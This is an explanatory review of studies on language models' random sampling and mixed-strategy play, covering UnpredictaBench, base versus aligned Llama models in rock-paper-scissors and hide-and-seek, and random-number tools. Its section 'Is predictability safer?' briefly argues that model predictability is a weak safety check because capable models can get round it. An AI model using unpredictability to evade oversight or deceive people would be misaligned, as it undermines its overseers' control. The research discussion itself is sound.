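The bias matters in most applications because they make separate calls. Zhao and colleagues told six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each and to place the correct answer evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B placed it at C in 55% of questions and at A in fewer than 5%. They also asked for descriptions of people to feed to an image generator, with proportions taken from the US census. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the prompt called for 20%, and 97% of the people Llama 4 Scout described were women. The prompt also asked for seven coat colors in equal numbers, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

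### Supplying the randomness from outside

Models do much better when given a random number to work with. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) begin by showing that Qwen3 and Gemini models fail without one. They collected 1,024 separate answers for each of several targets, including the digits 0 to 9, the interval from 0 to 1 and a bell curve. They ran goodness-of-fit tests, which give the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the model were sampling correctly. A probability below 0.05 conventionally counts as a failure. The highest in their main comparison, from Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve, was about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

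A number this small leaves no doubt that the answers are biased, but it does not measure how large the bias is, because a test with 1,024 answers also detects mild biases. Some of the biases were extreme. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it had to choose a number from 1 to 100. Changing the sampling settings did not make the models pass, even at temperatures up to 10, and the higher temperatures produced more invalid answers.

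Written reasoning did not solve the problem either. The models usually described the target distribution correctly in their reasoning, then picked a number without using any random process. In one example, according to a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, a random number generator had produced a 3, but the model answered 8.

Some preferences depend on where an option appears in the prompt. With the options in the order left, right, up, down, fire, the favorite was "up". When Gu and colleagues changed the order to up, down, left, right, fire, the favorites became "left" and "right". A preference for the middle of the list would explain both results. Shuffling the options before each call would make the totals more even, but the randomness would then come from the shuffling program.

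Gu and colleagues next put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked the model to turn it into a sample. One prompt gave 0.639 and seven colors. If the range from 0 to 1 is split into seven equal intervals, 0.639 falls in the fifth, so the answer is the fifth color, purple. A bell curve takes more arithmetic, because the model has to find the value that exceeds the given fraction of the distribution.

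Larger models did this well. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the bell curve. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed both. A model that can do the conversion evidently understands the target well enough, so the main reason it fails to sample unaided is that it lacks a random number.

Letting a model choose the seed for a pseudorandom number generator brings the bias back. The generator is a fixed calculation that turns the seed, a starting number, into a sequence that looks random. Gu and colleagues gave models the code for a generator and a new seed in each prompt, and Qwen3-8B worked out the correct digit without running the code 97.5% of the time. When the models had to pick their own seeds, they kept picking the same ones. Gemini models that could run code wrote suitable Python,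 but the system that ran it seemed to start from the same seed in every call and returned repetitive results. Sampling became reliable when the prompt told the model to seed the generator with something like the current time and the model did so. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed that instruction consistently, while Gemini 2.5 models sometimes did not.

### UnpredictaBench

Abaskohi, Peter West and colleagues built UnpredictaBench to test sampling on a much wider range of problems. It has 448 tasks based on 40 probability distributions. Some tasks name the distribution, and others describe a situation. In one, an engineer inspects six components with different chances of failure, and the model is asked how many fail. Other tasks show a short Python program that uses random numbers and ask for a possible output. There are also 20 tasks on shuffling short lists and 30 on unpredictable computer systems,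 such as networks with random delays.

The main score, KS@N, is the percentage of tasks on which *N* separate answers are statistically compatible with the true distribution. The letters stand for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test takes the share of the model's answers at or below that value and compares it with the share in 10,000 correct samples. The largest difference, D, determines a p-value, and the model passes the task if the p-value is at least 0.0001:

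KS@N = (number of tasks with p ≥ 0.0001) / (total number of tasks).

This standard is lenient. With 100 answers, a model passes if D is below about 0.22, so its cumulative shares can be wrong by more than 20 percentage points. With 20 answers, the limit is about 0.5. A model that always gives the more likely outcome of a 70/30 split has a D of 0.30, which passes with 20 answers and fails with 100. With a single answer, every model in the study scores 100%.

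| Model | KS@2 | KS@20 | KS@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9% | 77.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 74.2% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 68.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 87.0% | 58.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 33.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.9% | 16.8% | 3.4% |

Even by this standard, no model reached 40% at KS@100 in the main test, while an ordinary random number generator scored 100%. General ability predicted the results poorly. Qwen3.5-2B beat GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a model from its own series with about 200 times as many parameters. GPT-4o came second, despite giving the same answer 200 times in Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test. Most UnpredictaBench tasks have many possible values, and a model can pass if its answers are spread roughly over the right region.

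A model that produces varied text does not necessarily score well on UnpredictaBench. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the most varied text of seven models on a separate novelty test, but it scored 2.8% on UnpredictaBench's text and code tasks, the lowest of the seven.

Reasoning helped a little on the text and code tasks, raising the KS@100 of three models by 1 to 3.5 percentage points and leaving Qwen3.5-35B's unchanged at 3.3%. Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning contained a wider range of numbers than its final answers. Abaskohi and colleagues measured a KS@20 of 47% for the numbers in its reasoning and 17% for its final answers.

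Asking for ten values per reply had a larger effect, raising Nemotron-3 Super's KS@100 on these tasks from 35% to 52% and OLMo-3-7B's from 6% to 24%. But KS@N doesn't depend on the order of the values within a list.

The table's newest models date from early 2026. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) includes later ones on a related task, comparing models' probabilities with those an ideal reasoner would assign given the same evidence. It found no improvement across nine OpenAI models, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It also found that such measurements are getting harder. xAI's interface accepts requests for token probabilities but returns none for current Grok models, and Anthropic's main interface has never provided them. For those models, researchers have to collect many answers and count them.

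### How base models do on the same tests

Most of these results show only that aligned models sample badly. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor *D-Models and E-Models* tested base models, and the results for GPT, Claude and Gemini include no base versions for comparison. The evidence on whether post-training caused the problem comes from eight pairs of small open models in three of the studies.

| Study | Model | Measure | Base | Tuned |
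|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | TV, five targets | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TV, five targets | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | TV, five targets | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | TV, digits 0–9 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | TV, digits 0–9 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Abaskohi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | KS@100 | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | KS@100 | 11.3% | 2.8% |
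| | Ministral-3B | KS@100 | 17.8% | 16.6% |

Lower TV and higher KS@100 are better, so the base model did better in every pair, though only slightly for Ministral-3B. The TVs for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B were calculated from the probabilities Gu and colleagues report for each digit. The tuned Qwen3-8B gave 66% of its probability to one digit and 31% to another, while its base version gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

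The UnpredictaBench figures contradict Abaskohi and colleagues' own conclusion, mentioned earlier, that tuning slightly improved the score. The scores they report elsewhere for the tuned models are consistent only with the base models having scored higher, so their table seems to reverse the sign of the change.

Base models don't sample well either. All three base models in Jang and colleagues' comparison missed both uneven five-option targets by a total variation distance of at least 0.30. Tuning sometimes helps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came within 0.02 of the 70/30 split, while its base version was off by 0.15.

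The random-number studies used different prompts for base and tuned models, without checking how much the prompts mattered. Jang and colleagues checked this by giving the tuned Qwen2.5-7B the base model's prompt, which had three worked examples and no chat template. The tuned model's TV fell from 0.54 to 0.46, still more than twice the base model's 0.20. The prompt therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference, at least for this model.

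## Do base models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek better?

At both sizes, the Llama 3.1 base models score better than all four of their aligned versions in both games, but much worse than someone choosing moves with a fair die. West and Potts designed the opponent to exploit predictable play.

### The games and the opponent

Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. In the prompt for each round, West and Potts told the model which game it was playing, listed the earlier rounds of that game and asked for the next move. They sampled at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, so the model's moves followed its own probabilities.

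The opponent is a program with access to those probabilities. For each move, it adds up the probabilities of the next tokens that could begin the move's name, then rescales the three totals to sum to 1. It then plays whatever beats the most likely move. If rock has 90% of the probability, for example, it plays paper. It does not have access to the move the sampler will draw.

West and Potts call this opponent greedy because it only tries to win the current round. Each move becomes part of the history in the next prompt, so an ideal opponent would sometimes give up a round to make the model more predictable later.

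In hide-and-seek, the model picks one of several hiding places each round and the program searches the most likely one. The model loses if the program finds it and wins otherwise.

### How the scores work

The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Suppose a model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the opponent always plays paper, the model loses with rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors, so its expected net score is 20 − 50 = −30. An even mix has an expected score of 0, and a model that always makes the same move scores −100 against an opponent that always counters it.

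Hide-and-seek is simpler because it has no ties. If *q* is the probability of the likeliest hiding place, the program finds the model with probability *q*, and the net score is

(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*.

A model that chose evenly among *n* places would have *q* = 1/*n* and score 1 − 2/*n*. West and Potts give this ideal score as 71.4 points, which implies seven hiding places, since 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.714. A positive score in hide-and-seek can therefore still be poor.

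### The results

All figures in the table are percentages of rounds, except the net scores, which are in points.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net, rock-paper-scissors | Found, hide-and-seek | Net, hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 71.4 |
| **8B** | | | | | | |
| Base | 26.3 | 25.9 | 47.9 | −21.6 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-Instruct | 20.9 | 21.3 | 57.8 | −36.9 | 56.5 | −13.0 |
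| Tulu-SFT | 26.0 | 22.5 | 51.4 | −25.4 | 59.1 | −18.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | 23.2 | 18.7 | 58.1 | −34.9 | 75.0 | −50.0 |
| Tulu-Full | 21.3 | 17.3 | 61.4 | −40.1 | 77.6 | −55.2 |
| **70B** | | | | | | |
| Base | 34.4 | 16.2 | 49.4 | −15.0 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | 17.0 | 15.9 | 67.1 | −50.1 | 69.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | 26.4 | 25.9 | 47.7 | −21.3 | 46.9 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | 21.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | −34.0 | 65.1 | −30.2 |
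| Tulu-Full | 22.3 | 21.8 | 55.9 | −33.6 | 66.8 | −33.6 |

The difference is largest in hide-and-seek, where the base model leads the best aligned model by about 45 points at both model sizes. The program found the 70B base model in 24.5% of rounds and the 70B Llama-Instruct in 69%, nearly five times as often as it would have found a model that chose evenly among the hiding places.

Tulu-SFT comes second in three of the four comparisons, and falls behind Llama-Instruct only in hide-and-seek at 8B. In rock-paper-scissors it trails the base model by only 3.8 points at 8B and 6.3 at 70B. With 5,000 rounds per model, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.7 points, and perhaps more because rounds in the same game share a history. The 8B result is therefore fairly weak evidence that SFT by itself makes a model worse at rock-paper-scissors.

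At 70B, Tulu-SFT loses slightly fewer rounds than the base model, but the base model has the better net score because it wins more of the remaining rounds. The opponent always counters the model's most likely move, so the loss rate is roughly the average probability of that move. The similar loss rates therefore mean that the two models favor their top moves about equally. When they play something else, the base model more often picks the move that beats the opponent's move.

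That makes it vulnerable to a different opponent. If the program had copied the 70B base model's most likely move instead of countering it, and the model had made the same moves, the program would have won 34.4% of rounds and lost 16.2%, gaining 18.2 points instead of 15.0. So the greedy opponent does not always make the best reply even within a single round, and a better opponent might narrow or reverse the base model's small lead over Tulu-SFT. Hide-and-seek doesn't have this problem, because searching the most likely place is always the best choice for the current round.

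The larger base model does better than the smaller one in both games, although it does worse at picking single random numbers. Llama-Instruct gets worse with size in both games, and all three Tülu models get better.

### More predictable after a win

To see where the losses come from, West and Potts calculated determinism, the probability of the most likely move, for every round of rock-paper-scissors. The base models' determinism is usually near 0.5, well above the 0.33 of an even mix, but they rarely give one move a very high probability. Every aligned model is more predictable in some rounds than the base models ever are, and the 70B Llama-Instruct sometimes gives one move a probability of almost 1.

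West and Potts also found that every aligned model was more deterministic, on average, after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models were about equally deterministic after wins and losses, and slightly less so after ties.

The aligned models are less predictable after losses, and this is unlikely to be a side effect of how the opponent picks its moves. A model is most likely to lose when it is most predictable, so if its predictability carried over from one round to the next, it would be more predictable after losses.

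West and Potts compare this to people becoming more confident when a game goes well. The same results could also come from a habit common among human rock-paper-scissors players, who often repeat a move that has just won and switch after a loss. A player with this habit is easier to predict after a win, because repeating leaves only one possible move and switching leaves two. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six post-trained models for such habits, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The next move depended significantly on the previous result in 63 of 126 model runs, compared with 36 of 90 human players. But determinism doesn't measure which move a model favors, so we can't tell from the Llama results whether the aligned models were repeating their winning moves.

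### How much depends on the setup

Few real opponents could do what this program does, because someone playing against a chatbot sees its past moves but not its probabilities, and ten rounds are too few to learn much about them. The scores measure how much a very well-informed opponent can gain against a model, and an ordinary opponent would usually gain less.

The models also chose without reasoning first and had no random number generator. Newer models that have either may play differently.

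The program's probability estimates are approximate because they use only the first token of the reply, while West and Potts determined the actual move from the whole reply. If a model starts with a phrase such as "I choose", the first token is little help in predicting the move. West and Potts sometimes supplied the beginning of the reply to reduce this problem. Bad estimates make the opponent weaker, which improves the model's score. The base models' loss rates of 48% and 49% match their typical determinism of about 0.5, so the estimates seem to have worked for them. If the estimates worked less well for the aligned models, which are more prone to introductory phrases, those models are even more predictable than they appear in the table.

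Base and aligned models received different prompts, as they had for the random numbers, and this is a more serious concern. West and Potts did not repeat the games with identical prompts, or with the temperature adjustment they had used for the random numbers.

The order of the options can matter too. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, asked 20 post-trained models to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. All 20 correctly gave each move a probability of one third. But over 100 separate games, the total variation distance (TV) between their choices and that mix ranged from 0.11 for GPT-4-turbo to 0.67 for Qwen-2.5-Max, which made the same move every time. Listing the moves in a different order changed most models' choices. GPT-4.5-preview usually picked the move that beats the one listed first.

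Guo and colleagues also replaced the moves with meaningless strings of letters, to remove any preference for the word "rock". In a game with seven such options, OpenAI's o1 chose the first one 71% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 73% of the time. A seeker who knew this would find them about as often as the program found the 70B Llama-Instruct. So an aligned model could do badly at hide-and-seek just because it prefers a certain position in a list. If post-training strengthens that preference, it would still be responsible for the bad score, but for a reason that has little to do with strategy. Shuffling the hiding places before each round would test this, but West and Potts do not report doing so.

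### Noise or skill?

Even a player who knows nothing about rock-paper-scissors can average 0 against any opponent by picking moves at random. The base models may therefore do well against the greedy opponent because their choices are noisy, not because they understand the game better, and their score would be the same in either case.

One way to separate noise from skill is to change the payoffs so that an even mix is no longer safe. Zheng and colleagues did this by making rock's win over scissors count double, which raises paper's equilibrium share to one half. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tripled the stakes whenever rock meets paper. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, an opponent gains nothing from any move only when

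3*r* = *s*, 3*p* = *s* and *r* = *p*,

so the equilibrium is one fifth rock, one fifth paper and three fifths scissors. A player who keeps to equal thirds loses an average of two thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. A model that understands the payoffs should play more scissors when the stakes change, while a merely noisy one should not.

Another way to test play is to use an opponent with a weakness. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four post-trained models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, each with a pattern that a player could learn to exploit. In 90% of rounds, for instance, one kind of bot plays the move that beats its opponent's previous move. A random player wins a third of rounds against any of these bots, and winning consistently more requires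 spotting the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the bots with fixed rules. GPT OSS 120B did not, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

Trying to outguess an opponent can also be worse than playing at random. One of Zheng and colleagues' bots repeats its move after a loss and switches to the move it just beat after a win. People beat this bot by an average of 6.4 rounds, while the models lost to it by the same margin and would have done better by playing at random, which breaks even on average.

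None of these researchers tested base models. To do so, they could give a base model and its aligned version identical prompts and have each play three opponents: the greedy program, the same program in a game with uneven payoffs, and a bot with a fixed pattern. If the base model is only noisier, it should do better than the aligned version in the ordinary game, but it should not adjust to the new payoffs or win much more than a third of its rounds against the bot. The aligned model might beat the bot more often than the base model does, in which case post-training would have made it better at exploiting others but also easier to exploit.

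### Evidence from other base models

Apparently no one has published a replication of the two games with base models from another family. Ansari has extended the random-number result to 15 pairs of base and tuned models, but a model can be bad at picking random numbers and still play a game reasonably well, or the reverse.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), the closest larger study, measures how well models predict people's choices in games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games with two possible moves each. They gave each model the history up to a decision and calculated how strongly the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices correlated with what people did. After they excluded models that gave unusable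 answers or predicted poorly, the base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

Unlike West and Potts, Shapira and colleagues also gave both models in each pair the same prompt. The base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost, whether both received plain text or both received the chat template. So the difference in prompts does not explain the result for this task.

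The result reverses in games that people played only once, where there is no history. The aligned model predicted their choices better in 57 of 71 pairs. The aligned models' probabilities also correlated more strongly with the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, at 0.41 on average compared with 0.28 for the base models.

This is compatible with the rock-paper-scissors result because correlation does not penalize overconfidence. Suppose the equilibrium probability of a certain move is 60% in one game and 40% in another. A model that gives it 99% in the first and 1% in the second has a perfect correlation across the two games, yet an opponent could predict nearly all its moves. Alignment could therefore make models better at recognizing which move should be more likely but worse at leaving enough probability for the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They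 Can Describe* found the same pattern in GPT-4o, which always chose the more likely option. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests the two abilities separately by asking models to choose a mix and to carry out one they are given.

### Is predictability safer?

West and Potts suggest that models' poor play in these games may be good for safety, because people mostly use mixed strategies in competitive and sometimes deceptive situations, where a model that is good at being unpredictable could be dangerous. They also suggest that an agent bargaining for a user would need this ability, but they don't test either idea.

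The safety benefit of predictability is probably small. Predictability protects people only if the model cannot easily get around it, and larger models can already follow a stated distribution well when given a random number. It also makes an agent without a random number easier for its user's rivals to exploit.

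## Can current models play a mixed strategy when they reason or have a randomiser?

Current models play a mixed strategy almost perfectly when they have a random-number tool and the prompt states the probabilities. In a game, where they have to work out the probabilities themselves, some models rarely use the tool and others use it with the wrong probabilities. Reasoning without the tool does not solve the problem and sometimes makes a model more predictable.

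A player can choose the wrong probabilities or fail to carry out the right ones, and we can't tell from West and Potts's games which failure occurred. *Do Language Models Mix?*, by Joshua Foster of Western University in Canada, separates the two with a game in which a model must both choose probabilities and carry them out, and a task in which it must only carry them out. Foster tested six post-trained models, three of them open (Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash).

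### A bigger prize that should change nothing

In matching pennies, two players each pick one of two moves at the same time. One player wins if the moves match, and the other wins if they differ. The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt designed an asymmetric version, which Foster adapted. Row picks Top or Bottom, Column picks Left or Right, and Top counts as a match for Left. The base prize is *u*, and Row's prize for Top and Left is *u* multiplied by *k*, where *k* is 2, 4 or 8.

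| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row *ku*, Column *u* | Row *u*, Column 2*u* |
| Row plays Bottom | Row *u*, Column 2*u* | Row 2*u*, Column *u* |

In equilibrium, each player's mix has to make the opponent's two moves equally profitable, because otherwise the opponent would always play the better one. Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then earns

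- from Left: *pu* + 2(1 − *p*)*u* = (2 − *p*)*u*
- from Right: 2*pu* + (1 − *p*)*u* = (1 + *p*)*u*

These are equal only when *p* = 1/2. The multiplier *k* does not appear, because it affects none of Column's prizes.

Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Row earns *kqu* + (1 − *q*)*u* from Top and *qu* + 2(1 − *q*)*u* from Bottom. Setting these equal gives *kq* = 1, so *q* = 1/*k*.

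When Row's big prize grows from 2*u* to 8*u*, Row should therefore still play Top half the time, while Column should play Left an eighth of the time instead of half. If Row always plays Top to try to win the larger prize, Column can respond by always playing Right. Row then earns *u* per round, compared with 1.875*u* in equilibrium.

### Working out the mix and then picking a move

All six models went for the prize when they reasoned before answering. At *k* = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% of people who chose it in Goeree and Holt's experiment.

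Foster read the reasoning behind 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at the two higher values of *k*. In 45 of them, the reasoning included the model's own equilibrium probabilities, correctly stated. All 48 then gave reasons for a single move instead of randomizing. One Gemma 4 reply described equilibrium play as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

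This habit is defensible in a single round. If Column plays the equilibrium mix, Top and Bottom earn Row the same amount, so neither is a mistake. Foster's prompt described a one-time game and did not ask for a random choice. At *k* = 8, Top is the better move if Column plays Left more than an eighth of the time, as Haiku (16.7%) and GPT-6 Luna (23.1%) did. An opponent who knows about the habit can exploit it, and can learn about it by asking another copy of the model the same question.

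Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned differently in the two roles. As Row, it usually assumed that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it assumed that Row would play Top for the big prize, and it played Right every time at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. Row should play Bottom against a Column player that always plays Right.

The totals can also make a model look random when it is not. At *k* = 2 both players should mix evenly, and every model playing Row chose Top in about half its replies. But Foster had listed each move first in half of the prompts, and the models nearly always picked the first-listed move. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies and the other five models at least 96% of the time, so anyone who knew the order could have predicted nearly every move.

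### Guessing what the opponent will do

Models are less likely to consider a mixed strategy when a decision doesn't look like a textbook game, and real decisions rarely do. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) describes a startup that must launch either a luxury or an affordable product against a larger company trying to drive it out of business. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both companies choose the same product. If the larger company only wants to minimise the startup's earnings, the startup should choose luxury with a probability of 60%, which earns it an average of $6 million whatever its rival does.

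Models mostly tried to guess the rival's thinking instead. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the rival would expect the startup to try for $15 million and would block it by choosing affordable, so the startup should choose luxury. But a rival who anticipates this argument also chooses luxury, and the startup earns nothing.

Fixed habits also cause problems in repeated games. Zheng and colleagues modified rock-paper-scissors so that the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time, but both people and models kept playing each move about a third of the time. This is weak evidence that the models could not work out the equilibrium, because they were told only that a win is worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss, and had to learn the exact payoffs from the results of each round.

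The games against two simple bots are more informative. After a loss, many of the models usually switched to the move that their losing move would have beaten. For example, a model whose rock lost to paper would switch to scissors. One bot usually repeats a winning move, so it would play paper again and lose. The other usually switches to the move it has just beaten, so it would play rock and win again. If the model and this second bot keep to their habits, the model next plays paper, and the bot wins a third time with scissors.

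The models beat the first bot by an average of 4.5 rounds out of 50, and the habit that makes them lose to the second bot can also explain this win. People beat both bots. They became much more likely to repeat a winning move when they played the second bot, whereas the models hardly changed their play.

### When the prompt states the probabilities

Foster removed the opponent and the prizes to test only whether models can carry out a mixed strategy. Each prompt gave the model two letters and the probability with which to choose one of them. Foster tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

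Reasoning models almost always chose the likelier letter. In 960 replies with uneven probabilities, Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter and Luna chose it 6 times. Following the stated probabilities would mean choosing it about 166 times. Foster's error score is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the letter's actual share of replies. A model that always picks the likelier letter, and splits evenly when the two are equally likely, has an error of 15.4. The six models scored between 15.5 and 18.7. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's error, from 9.1 to 18.4, because its immediate answers had been more varied.

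Yang and Zhang had found the same pattern in older models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, 100 times for each probability. It almost always answered 0 when the probability was below 50% and 1 when it was above. Raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference, and seven other models behaved the same way. When the prompt made "sun" and "moon" equally likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" far more often, but it never chose "sun" when the prompt gave it a probability of 49%.

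The same thing happened when models derived the probabilities themselves. One prompt described a genetic fragment that fits genes A and B equally well. Of the fragments that fit only one gene, 1,000 belong to A and 1,500 to B, so assigning fragments that fit both to A 40% of the time preserves the ratio. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested reached this conclusion but then nearly always chose B. Over a dataset, that would make gene B look more active than it is.

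They also used a matching-pennies game in which the matching player wins or loses $1.50 after choosing heads and $1 after choosing tails. That player should choose heads 40% of the time. Models could again work out the strategy but not follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one move to the other as the payoffs changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed irregular patterns that were also wrong.

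A patrol game gives an idea of what such biases could cost. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one per request, and to give each server an equal chance so that an attacker could not exploit them. They repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who has learned the inspection rates will pick the server with the lowest one, and succeeds whenever the model inspects a different server:

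attack success = 1 − min(*p*_A, *p*_B, *p*_C, *p*_D).

Inspecting every server equally often limits the attacker's success rate to 75%, the lowest possible. The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server B or C in 99.7% of its replies, so it would stop about one attack in a thousand instead of one in four. The attacker would first need to watch many inspections, but it could do so if the patrol runs all day.

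### When models can see their past choices

Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities, with its earlier choices listed in the prompt.

For a 50/50 choice, this brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55%. They got there by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with 50% for a fair coin, so an opponent could guess the next letter from the last one. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each letter exactly five times, which happens in about a quarter of sequences from a fair coin.

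When the probabilities were uneven, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 treated them as quotas. Gemma 4 chose a letter with a probability of one third exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would give that count in about 12. Once the letter had appeared three times, an opponent could be fairly sure that it would not appear again. The other four models still chose the more likely letter nearly every time.

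Yang and Zhang found similar compensation when they asked for several answers in one reply. The first answer still changed abruptly when the target probability crossed 50%, but later answers compensated. For example, when a model should have answered 1 with a probability of 48%, it tended to answer 0 first and then 1.

### Adding a random-number tool

Some models play much better with a source of randomness, and others hardly benefit. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and told them they could use it if they found it useful. They still had to decide how to turn the number into a move.

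In the stated-probability task, every model used the tool in at least 99% of decisions and nearly always converted the number correctly. Haiku's error fell from 16.80 points to 2.13. The models had almost no room left to improve, because even perfect sampling would give an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models, which answered 120 times per probability, and 1.3 points for the open models, which answered 480 times.

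The game results varied much more. In the table, each arrow goes from reasoning without the tool to reasoning with it. Errors are in percentage points, and for the game they measure the distance from equilibrium.

| Model | Error, stated probabilities | Error, game | Tool use at *k* = 4 and 8 | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
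| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 85% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 62% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 62% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 7% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 94% | 56.2% → 13.7% |

The last column shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff an informed opponent could earn. For each prompt, Foster used half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best move and the other half to measure what that move earned, so that chance patterns would not count as weaknesses. With the tool, the opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but the other four models remained exploitable.

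Gemma 4 remained exploitable mainly because it stopped using the tool. It drew a number in 98% of decisions at *k* = 2, where the game gives no reason to prefer either move, but in only 7% at the higher values of *k*, where its reasoning usually led it to choose Top. Gemini's use of the tool fell from 100% at *k* = 2 to 38% at *k* = 8.

Nemotron used the tool nearly every time but with the wrong probabilities. As Column at *k* = 8, it played Left in 30.6% of replies instead of 12.5%. A Row player who always played Top would earn (1 + 7 × 0.306)*u*, or about 3.14*u*, two thirds more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.875*u*.

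The tool therefore corrects the sampling, but the model still has to choose the strategy. If the right mix is known in advance, Foster's results favor both stating it in the prompt and supplying the tool.

### Failures that do not involve chance

Models also miss equilibria that require no randomness, so poor sampling cannot be the whole explanation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

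When asked for an immediate answer, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round against copies of themselves, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined how Llama-3-8B reached its decision using the logit lens, a method that converts a model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. "Defect" was more likely through about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, which they call a cooperative override, before falling to 39% in the last layer. They could move the final probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to about 93% by adjusting one component of the internal state at a single layer.

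The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" trigger the override. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square" and kept the payoffs the same, the three larger models cooperated in only 36% to 52% of rounds.

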